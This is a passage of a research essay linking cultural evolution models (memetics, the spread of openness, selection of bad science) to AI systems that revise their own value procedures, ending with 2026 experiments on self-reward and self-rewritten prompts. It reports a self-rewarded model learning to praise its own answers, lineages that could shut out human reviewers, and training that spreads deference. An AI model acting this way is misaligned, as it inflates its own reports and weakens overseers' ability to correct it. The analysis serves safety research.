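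This is a serious objection to Stanovich's choice of whose interests count, which his theory doesn't justify. It is a weaker objection to the practice of evaluation, because someone can find that a belief is false, or that two commitments conflict, without first settling whether they have a self. An AI system whose standards all came from training could likewise discover a factual error in its value procedure, but it would have much more difficulty saying whose good the procedure ought to serve.

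### When the method of evaluation is also a meme

People learn how to evaluate ideas from other people, so methods of evaluation are memes too. Times Higher Education's *Break the shackles of genes and memes*, another review of the book, notes that science is a meme that people could use to filter the rest. A commenter on *Stanovich, ‘The Robot’s Rebellion’ (mini-review)*, a forum post, says that rationality is probably a memeplex as well. The commenter adds that rational reflection is unlikely to lead people to reject rationality, which makes rationality another example of self-endorsement.

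Stanovich concedes that there is no firm ground. He borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors repairing a boat at sea, who stand on some planks while they replace others, then stand on the new planks to replace the old. They may begin by standing on a rotten plank and lose everything. Stanovich is optimistic because science also tests its tools with other tools, and it has come a long way.

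That success depends on failed predictions exposing errors, but errors about value rarely get such clear feedback. A lineage of AI systems that revises its value procedure could keep a flaw in it for many generations, and could also change its standard for what counts as a flaw.

Checking a procedure against several standards catches more faults if the standards fail independently. Suppose a company checks its procedure against three standards, each of which misses a certain kind of fault 30% of the time. If the misses are independent, all three standards miss the fault in fewer than 3% of cases. If all three descend from the same earlier procedure and share its blind spot, they all miss it in 30% of cases, and the second and third checks make the company more confident without catching any more of these faults.

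Stanovich's own measure of progress doesn't remove this difficulty. Following the philosopher Robert Nozick, he looks for *rational integration*, in which what people want fits with what they would prefer to want. A system can improve that fit by correcting its desires or by dropping any standard that conflicts with them. The model in the opening example replaced a month-long trial because the human reviewers contradicted one another, which made its procedure better integrated but removed the reviewers from it.

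### Copying, reconstruction and the missing unit

Critics of memetics have asked what a meme is. Nettle, in *What is cultural evolution like?*, looks for memes in a cross-country running league in the north-east of England. The league began with pursuit races in which a pack of runners followed "hares", switched to ordinary racing after 1950, and later added handicaps and divisions. The meme could be the league's whole set of rules, but there has only been one such league, so those rules had no rivals. It could be the system of divisions, which resembles the Football League's and so has an ancestor in another sport. Nettle also expects pressure within a few years for men and women to run the same course, because of a general concern with equality. If the league made this change, the new rule would come partly from its earlier rules and partly from a general idea about equality, unlike the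 length of a child's nose, which is inherited from the parents' noses.

Dennett replies that the concept of a meme can be useful without a science built on it, just as biologists talk about predators without having a separate science of predators. Gil-White, in *Common misunderstandings of memes (and genes)*, blames both critics and advocates for taking the analogy with genes too literally. These replies are fair, but they still leave memes without agreed boundaries, so nobody can count a meme's descendants. Memetics never produced a meaningful research programme, according to the entry on cultural evolution in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

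The anthropologist Dan Sperber raised a different problem in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000). One item can cause another that looks like it without being copied in the sense that memetics requires. Suppose someone sees an irregular scribble for a few seconds and draws it from memory, the next person does the same with that drawing, and so on. After ten people, little of the original scribble remains. If the first drawing is a five-pointed star, the tenth is still a star, because each person recognises a star and draws it largely from their own knowledge rather than from the previous drawing.

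When people pass ideas on, they reconstruct them, and the results drift towards forms that are easy to think of, remember or use. Sperber and others call this *attraction*. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* emphasises that the causes can also lie outside the mind, as when the available materials pull a craft towards a certain design. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, adds that culture travels mainly through processes such as argument and selective trust, whose function may not be faithful copying. In *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) distinguish three nested kinds of theory. The broadest requires only that the mix of cultural items change over time, a narrower kind adds selection, and the narrowest, which includes memetics, adds replication.

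Experiments support the case for attraction. Researchers teach one person something, such as a made-up language or a random rhythm, then have that person teach a second, who teaches a third, and so on. Within about half a dozen steps, the language becomes regular and the rhythm gains a beat. Nettle points out that selection cannot be responsible, because everyone in the chain has exactly one teacher and one pupil. Selection may still matter outside the laboratory. The OECS entry suggests that attraction explains features that recur across cultures, while faithful transmission and selection explain how skills accumulate, though researchers dispute how the two interact.

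AI systems probably have attractors too, since all six models in Stroganov's experiment shared themes even though no run began with any text to inherit. If each rewrite of a value document closes 30% of the gap between the document and what models tend to write, less than 3% of the original difference remains after ten rewrites. Two companies that began with very different documents would end up with similar ones, without either document outcompeting the other. This change appears in the revision term of Price's equation, so a developer who watched only for selection would miss it. Attraction also doesn't ensure that the shared result is good.

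### The charge of circularity

Memetics is circular if the only evidence that a meme is good at spreading is that it has spread. Distin discusses this problem in *The Selfish Meme*. The biologist Jerry Coyne makes the same objection in *An evolutionary psychology book that shows the discipline's value* (2020), on the blog Why Evolution Is True, using the example of apple pie and ice cream. Calling the dessert a successful meme explains nothing, because people eat it for its taste, and an explanation would have to show why it tastes better than the alternatives. Coyne had earlier compared memetics to the idea that computers improved mainly because software was propagating itself.

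The philosopher Ruth Millikan also challenged the idea of selfish memes. She argued that people decide what to copy using minds that evolution and learning have adapted to human purposes. Those minds make mistakes, but she saw no reason to expect the mistakes to systematically produce memes with purposes of their own. Boudry and Hofhuis (2018), in *Parasites of the Mind*, agree that talk of selfish memes is empty unless someone can answer her challenge. They reject "panmemetics", the view that human culture consists only of selfish agents. They also refuse to call a custom a parasite merely because it lowers biological fitness, since that would make a preference for small families a parasite even among parents who were glad of it.

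They defend a smaller claim, that certain systems of *misbelief* are parasites because cultural evolution has designed them and they subvert their holders' interests. Misbelief can lead people to defeat their own purposes while trying to serve them, as the witch-hunters did when they tried to protect their neighbours. Dennett gives a more general answer to Millikan. An animal's drives only approximate what would be good for its genes, and a parasite such as the fluke can evolve to exploit the gap. He thinks memes can likewise exploit a gap between people's purposes and the mental habits that serve them. He also concedes that the idea of memes adds little in many modern cases. Physics explains why physicists use E = mc², and memes are relevant only to explaining why the equation appears on T-shirts worn by people who barely understand it.

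These replies show that a non-circular explanation has to name a feature, describe how it increases copying, and show that it would do so even if the belief were false. The demand that suspects name accomplices meets all three conditions, while the apple pie example fails the first. For value procedures, "it lasted because it was good at lasting" is also circular. "It lasted because any amendment needed the consent of a model trained on it" can be tested. A developer could remove the consent requirement from half of a set of otherwise identical lineages and compare the number of amendments in each half.

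### Memes and value procedures compared

| | Memes in human culture | Value procedures in AI lineages |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Disputed | Clear in a written document, unclear in trained behaviour |
| Copying | Mostly reconstruction | Exact for files, reconstruction when a new model learns from a text |
| Who selects | Many people with differing interests | Often one developer, or the current model |
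| Variation | Partly accidental, partly designed | Mostly designed |
| Host and replicator | Distinct, at least in part | Distinct for a prompt, hardly so for trained values |

Written procedures avoid some of the difficulties Nettle raises. A company can store every version of its document and trace each clause to the one it came from, which no historian can do for a proverb. A new clause's ancestry is still hard to trace if the current model wrote it by drawing on a rival's document or on a general opinion from its training.

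AI fits memetics better than human culture does when it comes to copying. Taking Children Seriously's *The Evolution of Culture* (2023) observes that ideas can outlive people only through faithful transmission, yet people keep modifying them, on purpose and by accident. If each retelling of a code with twenty rules preserves each rule with a probability of 95%, the whole code survives one retelling about 36% of the time and ten retellings almost never, whereas copying a file preserves all twenty rules. Nettle separates culture from genetics mainly because cells copy DNA regardless of what it does, while people care about what they pass on. Computers also copy files regardless of what the files do. Sperber's objection therefore loses its force while a lineage only copies its procedure, but regains it when a model rewrites the procedure or learns it afresh from a text.

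Memetic selection describes AI values less well when models redesign them deliberately. A running league's committee meets after each season to review successes and complaints and debate changes, and it rejects most inferior rules before anyone tries them. A model revising its value document does much the same, so most of the new text reflects the model's reasons, and studying how models revise helps predict the next version. Boudry's *Why mind viruses are real* reserves the richest sense of "mind virus" for beliefs shaped largely by blind selection, independently of human intentions. A clause that a model wrote deliberately doesn't have that origin. Dennett insists, though, that designed memes remain subject to natural selection in the end, like domesticated animals and genetically modified plants. A model may have excellent reasons for writing two clauses, but the one that is harder to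 amend will still tend to last longer.

Memes and value procedures also differ in how they are selected. People rarely use a proverb to decide whether to repeat it, but a self-revising system uses its current value procedure to judge the replacement, so the procedure under selection also provides the standard. Human culture comes closest to this in doctrines that tell believers how to assess doctrines, and Stanovich's rule about evaluation applies specifically to those memes.

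A parasite needs a host with interests of its own. People have such interests, since hunger and pain do not come from memes. In Stroganov's experiment, the trained model was also separate from its prompt, so a researcher could remove the prompt and ask the model whether it would accept it. For values acquired in training, there is no earlier version of the system with settled interests to consult. If Heylighen is right that AI systems have no inherent values, a bad value procedure may not harm the model at all, but it can still harm the people the model advises. The model could be like an animal that carries a virus dangerous to humans without falling ill, in which case its own condition would not reveal the problem.

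## Cultural evolution of learning rules and research methods

Memetics starts from the items that people copy, while a second body of theory starts from the people who copy them. Since the 1980s, biologists and anthropologists have built mathematical models of who learns from whom, and by what rule, to work out which traits become common. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, notes that both traditions rely heavily on selection, but that the second also tries to explain how humans came to have culture. The second tradition doesn't require replicators, since a trait can spread even if everyone who learns it alters it a little.

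*Acculturation orientations affect the evolution of a multicultural society* describes two of the rules. In frequency-based learning, the chance of adopting a trait depends on how common it is. In success-based learning, people prefer to copy those who are doing well. Acerbi, Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *Regulatory Traits in Cultural Evolution*, use a standard formula for conformity, in which a person adopts a custom that a fraction x of the population has with probability

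x + x(1 − x)(2x − 1)

If everyone chooses again by this rule each time, a custom that 70% of people have spreads to 78% after one round, 88% after two and 96% after three, regardless of its merits.

These rules are often useful. Copying a successful farmer is an easy way to find good seed, and copying the majority in a strange town is usually safer than experimenting. But people also tend to indiscriminately copy those they admire, so a teenager may copy a film star's smoking as well as their haircut. In this theory, the same rule can therefore spread both helpful and harmful traits.

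Most models treat learning rules as fixed, often by genes. Jansson cites evidence from experimental and developmental psychology that children may instead learn many of these rules through experience and from other people. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* reports that how much people rely on learning from others differs between cultures and may change within a generation. If people learn their learning rules, the rule a person has now can affect whether they ever adopt a different one, much as a value procedure governs its own revision.

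### When people copy one another's openness

The closest human precedent for selection among self-revising procedures is a model by Ghirlanda, Enquist and Nakamaru (2006), in *Cultural evolution developing its own rules*. It describes each person by two numbers between 0 and 1. Openness, p, is how readily the person adopts other people's traits, and persuasiveness, q, is how readily others adopt theirs. When one person observes another, the observer copies the other's openness and persuasiveness with a probability equal to the observer's openness times the other's persuasiveness.

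Populations in the model evolve rapidly towards people who are hard to influence and good at influencing others, even though openness is neither good nor bad for anyone and genes play no part. An open person keeps changing until they happen to copy someone closed, and then they stop. The textbook chapter *Social learning of social learning rules* compares this to a room where one stubborn person wears a red T-shirt and everyone else copies the colour of one another's, so that the whole room ends up in red if nothing else interferes.

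In a later reply to critics, Ghirlanda, Acerbi and colleagues (2010), in *The Sometimes Evitable Route to Conservatism and Persuasiveness*, worked out how much each number contributes. Let P and Q be the population's average openness and persuasiveness. A person with values p and q keeps them for an average of 1/(pQ) interactions before copying someone else. During that time, others copy them about

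Pq/(pQ)

times. Suppose both averages are 0.5. An average person keeps their values for four interactions, and one other person copies them. Doubling persuasiveness to its maximum of 1 raises this to two copies. Cutting openness to 0.05 keeps the values in place for forty interactions and yields ten. Persuasiveness can't exceed 1, but openness can fall towards zero, and the number of copies then grows without limit. Openness therefore falls faster than persuasiveness rises, and once hardly anyone is open, persuasive people have few people left to persuade.

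The critics, Xue and Costopoulos, added copying errors, smaller changes at each interaction, and a spatial structure in which people meet their neighbours. Openness and persuasiveness still ended within about 0.1 of the original results.

*Regulatory Traits in Cultural Evolution* extends the idea to other traits that affect their own transmission. In one simulation, the trait people copied was the number of others they were willing to learn from, which could be anything from 1 to the whole population of 100. The average fell towards the minimum for the same reason that openness falls. In another, people copied either conformity or a preference for rare traits, and the population never settled. When most people preferred rare traits, conformists adopted that preference because it was common, while those who already held it switched to conformity because it was rare. So not every trait that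 governs copying protects itself, as low openness does by blocking its own replacement.

The closed people in these models can no longer learn from anyone else, but they can still change. In the simplest simulation, each person has a 1% chance per time step of acquiring a new level of openness at random. Similarly, a lineage of AI systems could rewrite its value document every week while ignoring every outside reviewer.

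### Why people stay partly open

Ghirlanda and colleagues considered their first result too extreme, because real people do not refuse all new information. In *Cultural evolution and individual development of openness and conservatism*, Acerbi, Enquist and Ghirlanda (2009) explored whether the missing factor was that people have to learn a good deal before anyone wants to copy them.

In their first model, this is not enough by itself. People are either open or closed, and either effective or ineffective at passing on their traits. Everyone starts out open and ineffective. When an open person observes an effective one, they try to adopt one of that person's two traits, chosen at random, and have a given chance of success. A beginner who becomes closed first can never become effective, while one who becomes effective first usually closes later. With a hundred interactions in a lifetime and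 a 50% chance of success at each attempt, 46% of the population is closed and effective and only 4% is open and effective, so 92% of the people a beginner could learn from are closed.

In the second model, each person has a repertoire of features, such as opinions, clothes or ways of playing music, and a preference for each feature. The chance that an observer copies someone is the average, over all features, of the observer's preference for the feature times the feature's value in the other person. For example, if the observer's preferences are 0.9 and 0.2 and the other person's features are 1.0 and 0.5, the chance is (0.9 + 0.1)/2, or 50%. Observers copy preferences as well as features. Newborns have no features and the strongest possible preference for every feature.

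Acerbi and colleagues simulated 100 people with an average lifetime of 100 interactions. The result depended on how much culture a person could absorb at once. With ten features and a 25% chance of adopting each trait when copying someone, the population stayed open, because beginners needed many interactions to acquire enough features to attract imitators. Those who closed early had few features, so few people copied their closedness. At 50%, beginners could adopt an older person's features and low preferences together within a few interactions, and the population closed. At 5%, people copied little, because hardly anyone acquired enough features to attract imitators. With fifty features, openness persisted even when copying was extremely efficient.

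The textbook chapter reports a similar pattern in a simplified version with 1,000 people. Average openness settled at about 0.12 with ten possible traits and 0.4 with fifty. Longer lives and faster learning both made the population less open.

Some evidence suggests that people, like the individuals in the model, become less open and change more slowly as they age. Long-term personality studies find that older people score lower on openness to experience, and that personality changes more between 30 and 50 than between 50 and 70. Mental speed and working memory decline at a steadier rate, so the slowdown in personality change is unlikely to be simply a by-product of an ageing brain. But this evidence concerns individual lives and is compatible with other explanations, including genetic ones. Acerbi and colleagues knew of no data that directly tested their predictions about repertoire size.

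A later model shifts attention to the people who influence others. Enquist, Jansson and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural traits operating in senders are driving forces of cultural evolution*, distinguish receiver traits, such as trust in strangers, from sender traits, such as the ability to argue well. Let β be the death rate and p₀ the rate at which people without a trait influence one another. A sender trait lasts if it raises the rate of influence above p₀ + β, while a receiver trait lasts only if it lowers the rate below p₀ − β. If p₀ is 0.05 and β is 0.02, these thresholds are 0.07 and 0.03.

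Sender and receiver traits differ because a sender trait is active while its owner passes it on, but a receiver trait has no effect until the receiver already has it. From then on, a receiver trait can contribute to its own survival only by preventing its loss. However, a sender trait can preserve an openness trait that would otherwise die out, if the two work well together. For example, teaching skill might support a willingness to be taught. Openness then survives because of the sender traits that accompany it, and it could disappear if those traits changed.

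### Laboratories selected for output

The traits in these models are neither true nor false. Research methods are more like value procedures because people adopt them to find something out. Smaldino and McElreath (2016) argue in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* that selection has made some methods worse at this. Scientists who publish more get more jobs and train more students, who learn their methods, so methods that lead to more publications become more common. The argument doesn't assume that anyone cheats or changes their methods in response to incentives.

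*Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects a real effect. In 1962 the psychologist Jacob Cohen published a widely cited warning that most psychology experiments had too little of it. For historical evidence, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect small effects, which are common in these fields, was 0.24, so tests missed about three out of four real effects of that size. Average power showed no sign of rising over the period.

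Higher power requires much larger samples. In a simple comparison of two groups with the usual 5% threshold for significance, detecting such an effect with power of 0.24 takes about 80 people per group, and power of 0.8 takes nearly 400. A lab that runs five small studies instead of one large one has five chances of a publishable result.

The figures show that repeated advice failed, but not why. Scientists may have knowingly chosen the cheaper studies. Smaldino and McElreath suspect that selection also played a part, because common misunderstandings of statistics mostly make positive results easier to obtain, while those that hurt careers are much rarer. This pattern suggests selection, but it could also arise because scientists who want to succeed are slower to notice errors that help them.

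To test whether the mechanism could work, they simulated 100 labs that investigate hypotheses, of which 10% are true. A lab's power W is again its chance of detecting a true effect, but here it covers the entire process of investigation, including choices about how to analyse the data. It can therefore be high even if samples are small. Effort e, between 1 and 100, is the care a lab takes to avoid false positives. The false positive rate is

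α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

and the chance of starting a new investigation at each time step is

h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

so care reduces both errors and output. Labs can publish only positive results when they test a new hypothesis. With power at 0.8, the formulas give these averages over 100 time steps, roughly a lab's lifetime:

| Effort | False positive rate | Findings published | True findings | Share that is false |
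|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 7.8 | 5.0 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 19.9 | 6.1 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 68.0 | 8.0 | 88% |

The least careful lab publishes almost nine times as much as the most careful one. It also makes more true discoveries because it tests more hypotheses, but readers can't tell which eight of its 68 findings are true.

At each time step, the simulation draws ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then draws another ten, and the one with the most credit founds a new lab with nearly the same methods. When power could evolve and effort was constant, power and the false positive rate both rose to 100%, so labs confirmed every hypothesis they tested. Because no real institution would tolerate that, and institutions can check some aspects of power, Smaldino and McElreath held power at 0.8 and let effort evolve from a starting value of 75. Over a million time steps, effort collapsed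 and the rate of false discoveries rose.

The decline did not depend on careless people running the labs. Only 1% of new labs differed from their parent in effort, typically by about one point, and increases were as likely as decreases. Studies by other researchers, including *Randomly auditing research labs*, have since reproduced the decline.

### Replication and the labs that escape

A standard way to catch errors in science is for another lab to repeat the study. Smaldino and McElreath added replication to the simulation on favorable terms. Labs could publish every replication, for half the credit of a new finding. A lab gained a tenth of a paper's credit when its finding was replicated, and lost a hundred papers' worth when a replication failed. At first 1% of studies were replications, and this share could evolve.

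Effort still collapsed. The 2016 paper reported that the replication rate rose gradually to about 8%, but Smaldino and McElreath's 2023 *Correction to ‘The natural selection of bad science’* explained that a coding error had made every lab use the initial replication rate instead of the rate it inherited. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the model in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* and found a brief surge in replication that the error had hidden, but the conclusion about effort held. In separate runs with a fixed replication rate, effort declined more slowly but still declined, even when half of all studies were replications.

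The reason is that, with enough replication, careful labs can do better on average because many careless labs are caught and penalized, but the careless labs that are not caught have the best records. Suppose half the labs are careless and 60% of those are caught. Then one lab in five is careless but not caught, and a random sample of ten labs includes at least one of these 89% of the time. If the lab with the most credit founds the next one, the founder will usually be a careless lab that was not caught.

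Selecting only the top performers thus rewards methods with variable results. *The Cultural Evolution of Science* (Wu, O'Connor and Smaldino, 2022) describes a related model by O'Connor in which labs choose between safe and risky research. Under this kind of selection, risky research can win because its rare successes are so large, provided that successful labs can pass on whatever made them succeed. When such success is too hard to repeat, selection favours the safe labs.

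The basic decline also occurs under a less harsh rule. A follow-up paper, *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, tested a version in which any lab could reproduce, with a probability proportional to its publications. The results were only slightly less dramatic.

### When selection favours methods that work

Good methods do spread. Smaldino and McElreath stress that many scientists work rigorously and make discoveries that others confirm or use, partly because careers also depend on the quality of the work and the esteem of colleagues. Selection also improves methods in some models. In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2021) let labs invest in theory, which helps them pick hypotheses that are more likely to be true. This restored high effort even without replication, and it worked better when labs had to choose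 between stronger and weaker hypotheses than when they were simply given the stronger ones.

The most general hopeful argument is that people copy success. A farmer who notices that a neighbour's field yields more can copy the neighbour's methods without knowing why they work, and if many farmers do so, good methods spread and bad ones disappear. Learning from results can also keep individuals open to learning from others. *Unpredictable benefits of social information* describes a model in which 1,000 individuals evolve over 10,000 generations, and each can come to rely more on learning from others after adopting a beneficial trait. In Ghirlanda's model, individuals could not find out whether copying had helped them, so they had no such reason to stay open.

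But success-based copying amplifies whatever people count as success. If scientists are considered successful for publishing a lot, copying successful scientists speeds up the decline, as Smaldino and McElreath point out. The farmer's rule works because the farmer judges the neighbour's success by the harvest, which is what the method is supposed to produce.

Copying can select only from methods that somebody has already tried. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann et al., 2023) discusses research on professional players of the board game Go, who lose games when they use bad methods. Their decisions barely improved from 1950 to 2016, as measured by a superhuman Go program, then improved suddenly after Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Players adopted some of AlphaGo's moves and began to find new ones themselves. They had received prompt and accurate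 feedback for 66 years, but had lacked better alternatives to select.

Competition between groups can also favour good methods where competition within groups does not. Suppose there are two institutes with 100 labs each. In the first, 80 labs are careful, and in the second, 20 are. Within each institute, a careless lab leaves 20% more successors than a careful one, but funders give the first institute three times as much support per lab because its findings hold up. If careful and careless labs leave 1.5 and 1.8 successors there, and 0.5 and 0.6 in the second institute, the next generation looks like this:

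| | Careful labs | Careless labs | Share careful, before | Share careful, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First institute | 120 | 36 | 80% | 77% |
| Second institute | 10 | 48 | 20% | 17% |
| Both together | 130 | 84 | 50% | 61% |

Care becomes rarer within each institute but more common overall. Wu and colleagues report a proposal by Tiokhin and others to use this effect by rewarding labs, departments or collaborations instead of individual scientists. That would also give credit for mentoring and careful peer review, which improve other people's work but add little to a scientist's own publication list.

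The effect wears off if nothing renews the differences between groups. After ten generations at the same rates, only 39% of the first institute's labs would be careful. The effect also depends on what the funders reward. If they rewarded the number of papers, the second institute would get more money per lab, and competition between the institutes would speed up the spread of carelessness. Some theorists think competition between groups explains why people cooperate with strangers, but others dispute this.

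Whether selection improves or degrades a method thus depends largely on whether its results affect the people who use it. A farmer with a bad method goes hungry, but a scientist with one may get promoted while the method harms readers who believe the findings. Smaldino and McElreath treat rigorous research as a public good that gives everyone knowledge but doesn't give the rigorous scientist more successors.

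Their formulas show that the feedback has to do more than take away all credit for false findings. With that credit gone, the labs with efforts of 75 and 15 would earn 5.0 and 6.1 for their true findings. For the more careful lab to earn more on average, each false finding has to reduce its lab's credit by about 1.1 papers, which cancels the credit for the finding and takes away a tenth of a paper more. If the penalty is a hundred papers, exposing one false finding in ninety would be enough. Even this may fail if only the top performers have successors, as the labs that escaped show.

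Feedback can also come from someone who benefits from the error. Wu and colleagues describe a model by Holman and Bruner in which scientists use different methods, and a company funds those whose methods happen to produce results it likes. The funded scientists become more productive and train more students. None of them has to be dishonest, because the company selects among honest people. Holman and Bruner compare this to the approval of drugs for irregular heartbeats, where any mistake harmed the patients.

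The same review describes another model, by Akerlof and Michaillat, in which there is no outside funder and academics prefer to give tenure to people who work on topics like their own. The prevailing approach persists even when it is bad, because its followers decide who joins them. This resembles self-endorsement, except that the academics select methods indirectly, by judging the people who use them.

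### From human learners to AI successors

The idea that a trait can control its own replacement carries over most directly from Ghirlanda's model. An amendment clause does this just as a person's openness does. The rest of the setting differs, because people in the model meet at random and can learn from anyone, while an AI system usually has one main predecessor and a developer decides what it inherits. Persuasiveness may still matter, but mainly for convincing the evaluator or other developers who might borrow the procedure.

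The protection of openness that Acerbi and colleagues found looks weaker for AI. A person needs years of openness to acquire a repertoire worth copying, but a successor can inherit its predecessor's skills and its closed value procedure at once. In the simulations with ten features, raising the chance of adopting each trait from 25% to 50% was enough to make the population closed, and copying a file transfers everything. A very large repertoire preserved openness in the model even when copying was highly efficient, but only because newborns still had to accumulate it gradually.

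Developers can restore the openness that copying removes. Everyone in the model is born fully open, and short lives keep a population open by bringing in more newborns. A developer could have much the same effect by giving every new AI system an amendment rule written by people, whatever rule the previous system had ended up with. But this would discard any improvements that earlier systems had made to the rule.

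Competition may not keep AI systems open to criticism of their values. A system that learned nothing from others might soon fall behind, but openness need not be a single trait. In the 2009 model, people have a separate preference for each feature, so someone might welcome new recipes while rejecting new opinions. An AI system could likewise adopt every useful programming technique it encountered but accept no outside criticism of its values.

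The main finding from the simulated labs that applies to AI development is that selection on output can favor careless methods without bad intentions. Selection can also be stronger in AI development, since the simulation picks the best of ten labs and a developer could pick the best of twenty candidates. If one candidate in five is careless and goes uncaught, a sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one such candidate, and a sample of twenty has a 99% chance. The labs' small, random changes in effort do not carry over, because a model can rewrite a method completely in one generation. Such rewrites could make a decline much faster, but they would also let a developer restore a careful method at once if someone noticed the problem and had kept a copy.

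Replication could work better for AI than for human science when testing factual claims. Smaldino and McElreath thought that replication would stop the decline only if other labs repeated every published study several times, which they considered implausible. An AI developer can often rerun a test of a factual claim thousands of times at little cost. But rerunning the same value procedure on a question of value would mostly repeat the first run's judgement, including any mistake built into the procedure.

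## Experiments with AI systems that revise or select their own values

Nobody has yet let AI systems pass a value procedure through many generations with permission to rewrite every part of it. The experiments of 2026 each test part of this process. In some, a value changes over repeated rounds of training while the rule for choosing among answers stays fixed. In others, models rewrite their own instructions or method of improvement, but the trained model stays the same. Researchers who tried the full process would also lack an independent measure of whether the last procedure tracked value better than the first.

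### A judge that picks the training answers

The most direct measurement of selection on a value comes from a five-week project that a researcher described on the forum LessWrong in July 2026. The researcher trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to have either a preference for risky gambles or a tendency to write insecure code. In each later round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt, a judge kept the two it preferred, and the model trained on those two. The researcher then measured the value again on prompts the model had not trained on. For the gambling models, the measure was the share of answers in which the model chose the risky option.

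Two measurements predicted how the value would change. The *spread* is the standard deviation of the value across the six answers. The *agreement* is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the value. Their product is the expected difference in the value between the answers the judge keeps and all the answers. Suppose half of a model's answers choose the gamble, the spread is 0.4 and the agreement is 0.5. About 70% of the kept answers should then choose the gamble (0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7), and after training the model should gamble at about that rate. If all six answers are alike, the spread is zero and selection by any judge cannot change the model's value.

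Over 367 rounds, the product accounted for about 80% of the variation in these gaps. The researcher could also forecast a whole run from its first round. On a scale from 0 to 1, the forecasts missed the final value by 0.118 on average, compared with 0.431 for a forecast of no change. The value changed mostly in the first few rounds and then levelled off.

Changing either quantity changed the outcome. One run had stalled because its answers had become too similar, and it started moving again when the researcher mixed in answers from the original model. In another run, the taste for gambling had risen almost to the top of the scale, and it began to fall when the researcher replaced the judge with a rule that always chose the least risky answer. Each intervention was tested in only one run.

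This supports the first three premises of the argument for a trained value, at least over a handful of rounds. Answers varied, the model came to resemble the answers it was trained on, and the judge chose those answers. It also shows how the fourth premise could hold, because agreement requires only a correlation between the judge's choices and the value. A judge that is neutral about gambling will still make a model more reckless if it selects lively answers and the reckless ones happen to be livelier.

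The judge stayed fixed in these runs, whereas in a self-revising procedure it would change along with the model. Even with a fixed judge, agreement was hard to predict because it depends on the answers being judged, which training kept changing. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, the shifts in agreement moved some runs up the scale and others down.

A trait can also spread when nobody is evaluating it. Soubki and colleagues, whose version of the Price equation tracks such traits, tested it on a model's deference to its users. They gave a very small model multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with an answer supposedly suggested by someone. The suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They measured deference by how far a wrong suggestion shifted the model's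 answers towards it. The equation's estimates closely followed this measure through 100 training updates.

Rewarding correct answers can also reward deference. Suppose half of a model's answers follow the suggestion, which is right 90% of the time, and the other half come from the model's own working, which is right 60% of the time. Then 60% of the correct answers follow the suggestion, so training that makes correct answers more likely also makes deference more likely. If the suggestion is right only 10% of the time, deferential answers make up 14% of the correct ones, and the same training discourages deference.

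Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general way to measure such pressures, called Trait Selection Decomposition. The method quantifies which parts of reinforcement learning, or training that rewards good outputs, make a given trait more common. The aim is to find the pressures that spread unwanted traits, so that developers can change the training instead of correcting each trait afterwards. Developers could also apply the method to the habits that make up a value procedure, such as how readily a model accepts correction, if they can score those habits in individual outputs.

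### A model that sets its own reward

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small version of Qwen3.5 using rewards it gave itself. The model answered 2,400 prompts, mostly moral dilemmas and questions about itself, and after each answer chose a reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria. In half of the 60 runs, Zhong told the model when requesting the reward that training was under way and that it could "use this chance to shape yourself". In the other half, Zhong only asked for a grade. The grading reply earned a reward only for containing a valid number, so training did not directly encourage generous grades.

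All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but they produced very different models. Some claimed human-like feelings, one wrote like a party loyalist, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. The original model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, but the trained models gave identities that included Llama-3, which is another company's model, and the Guardian Angel of China. One learned to include praise in its answers, describing a "complete and well-structured draft" that deserved ten out of ten.

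That last model resembles Barker's fortune-teller, who asked the crystal ball about itself. The variation across runs is just as important. With a separate judge, two measurements from the first round roughly predicted where a value would end up. Here, each model graded itself, so early accidents could change both the answers and the grading standard, giving chance differences more opportunity to grow. A biologist would call the accidents drift, but selection by each model's own grades could then have amplified them.

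Zhong calls this a toy project and did not test most of the design choices separately. The model was very small, and many of the trained versions answered yes to almost any question, so their claims to have feelings are hard to interpret. A larger model might grade itself more consistently, but that would not show that its standard was good.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In Stroganov's experiment, the models rewrote only their system prompts, and their training stayed the same. Each model also decided which drafts to keep, so the share it rejected is a rough measure of how strongly it selected among them. Claude Opus 4.5 kept 25 of its 88 drafts, while GPT-4o kept 243 of 252 and so did almost no selection. GPT-4o's prompts still changed constantly, and about 30% of the distinct words in a typical version were new to that version.

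To find out whether the changes were improvements, Stroganov ran a blind audit of the runs in which models were asked to create better versions of themselves. He took questions that the models had used in their own tests and generated new answers under the old prompt and under its replacement. The same model, working under the old prompt, then picked the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced each one. It judged each pair twice, in opposite orders, and a verdict counted only if it was the same both times.

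| Model | Runs that stopped | Drafts rejected | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No consistent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 71.6% | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68.2% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18.1% | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 15.8% | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 43.8% | not audited | not audited | not audited |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 3.6% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

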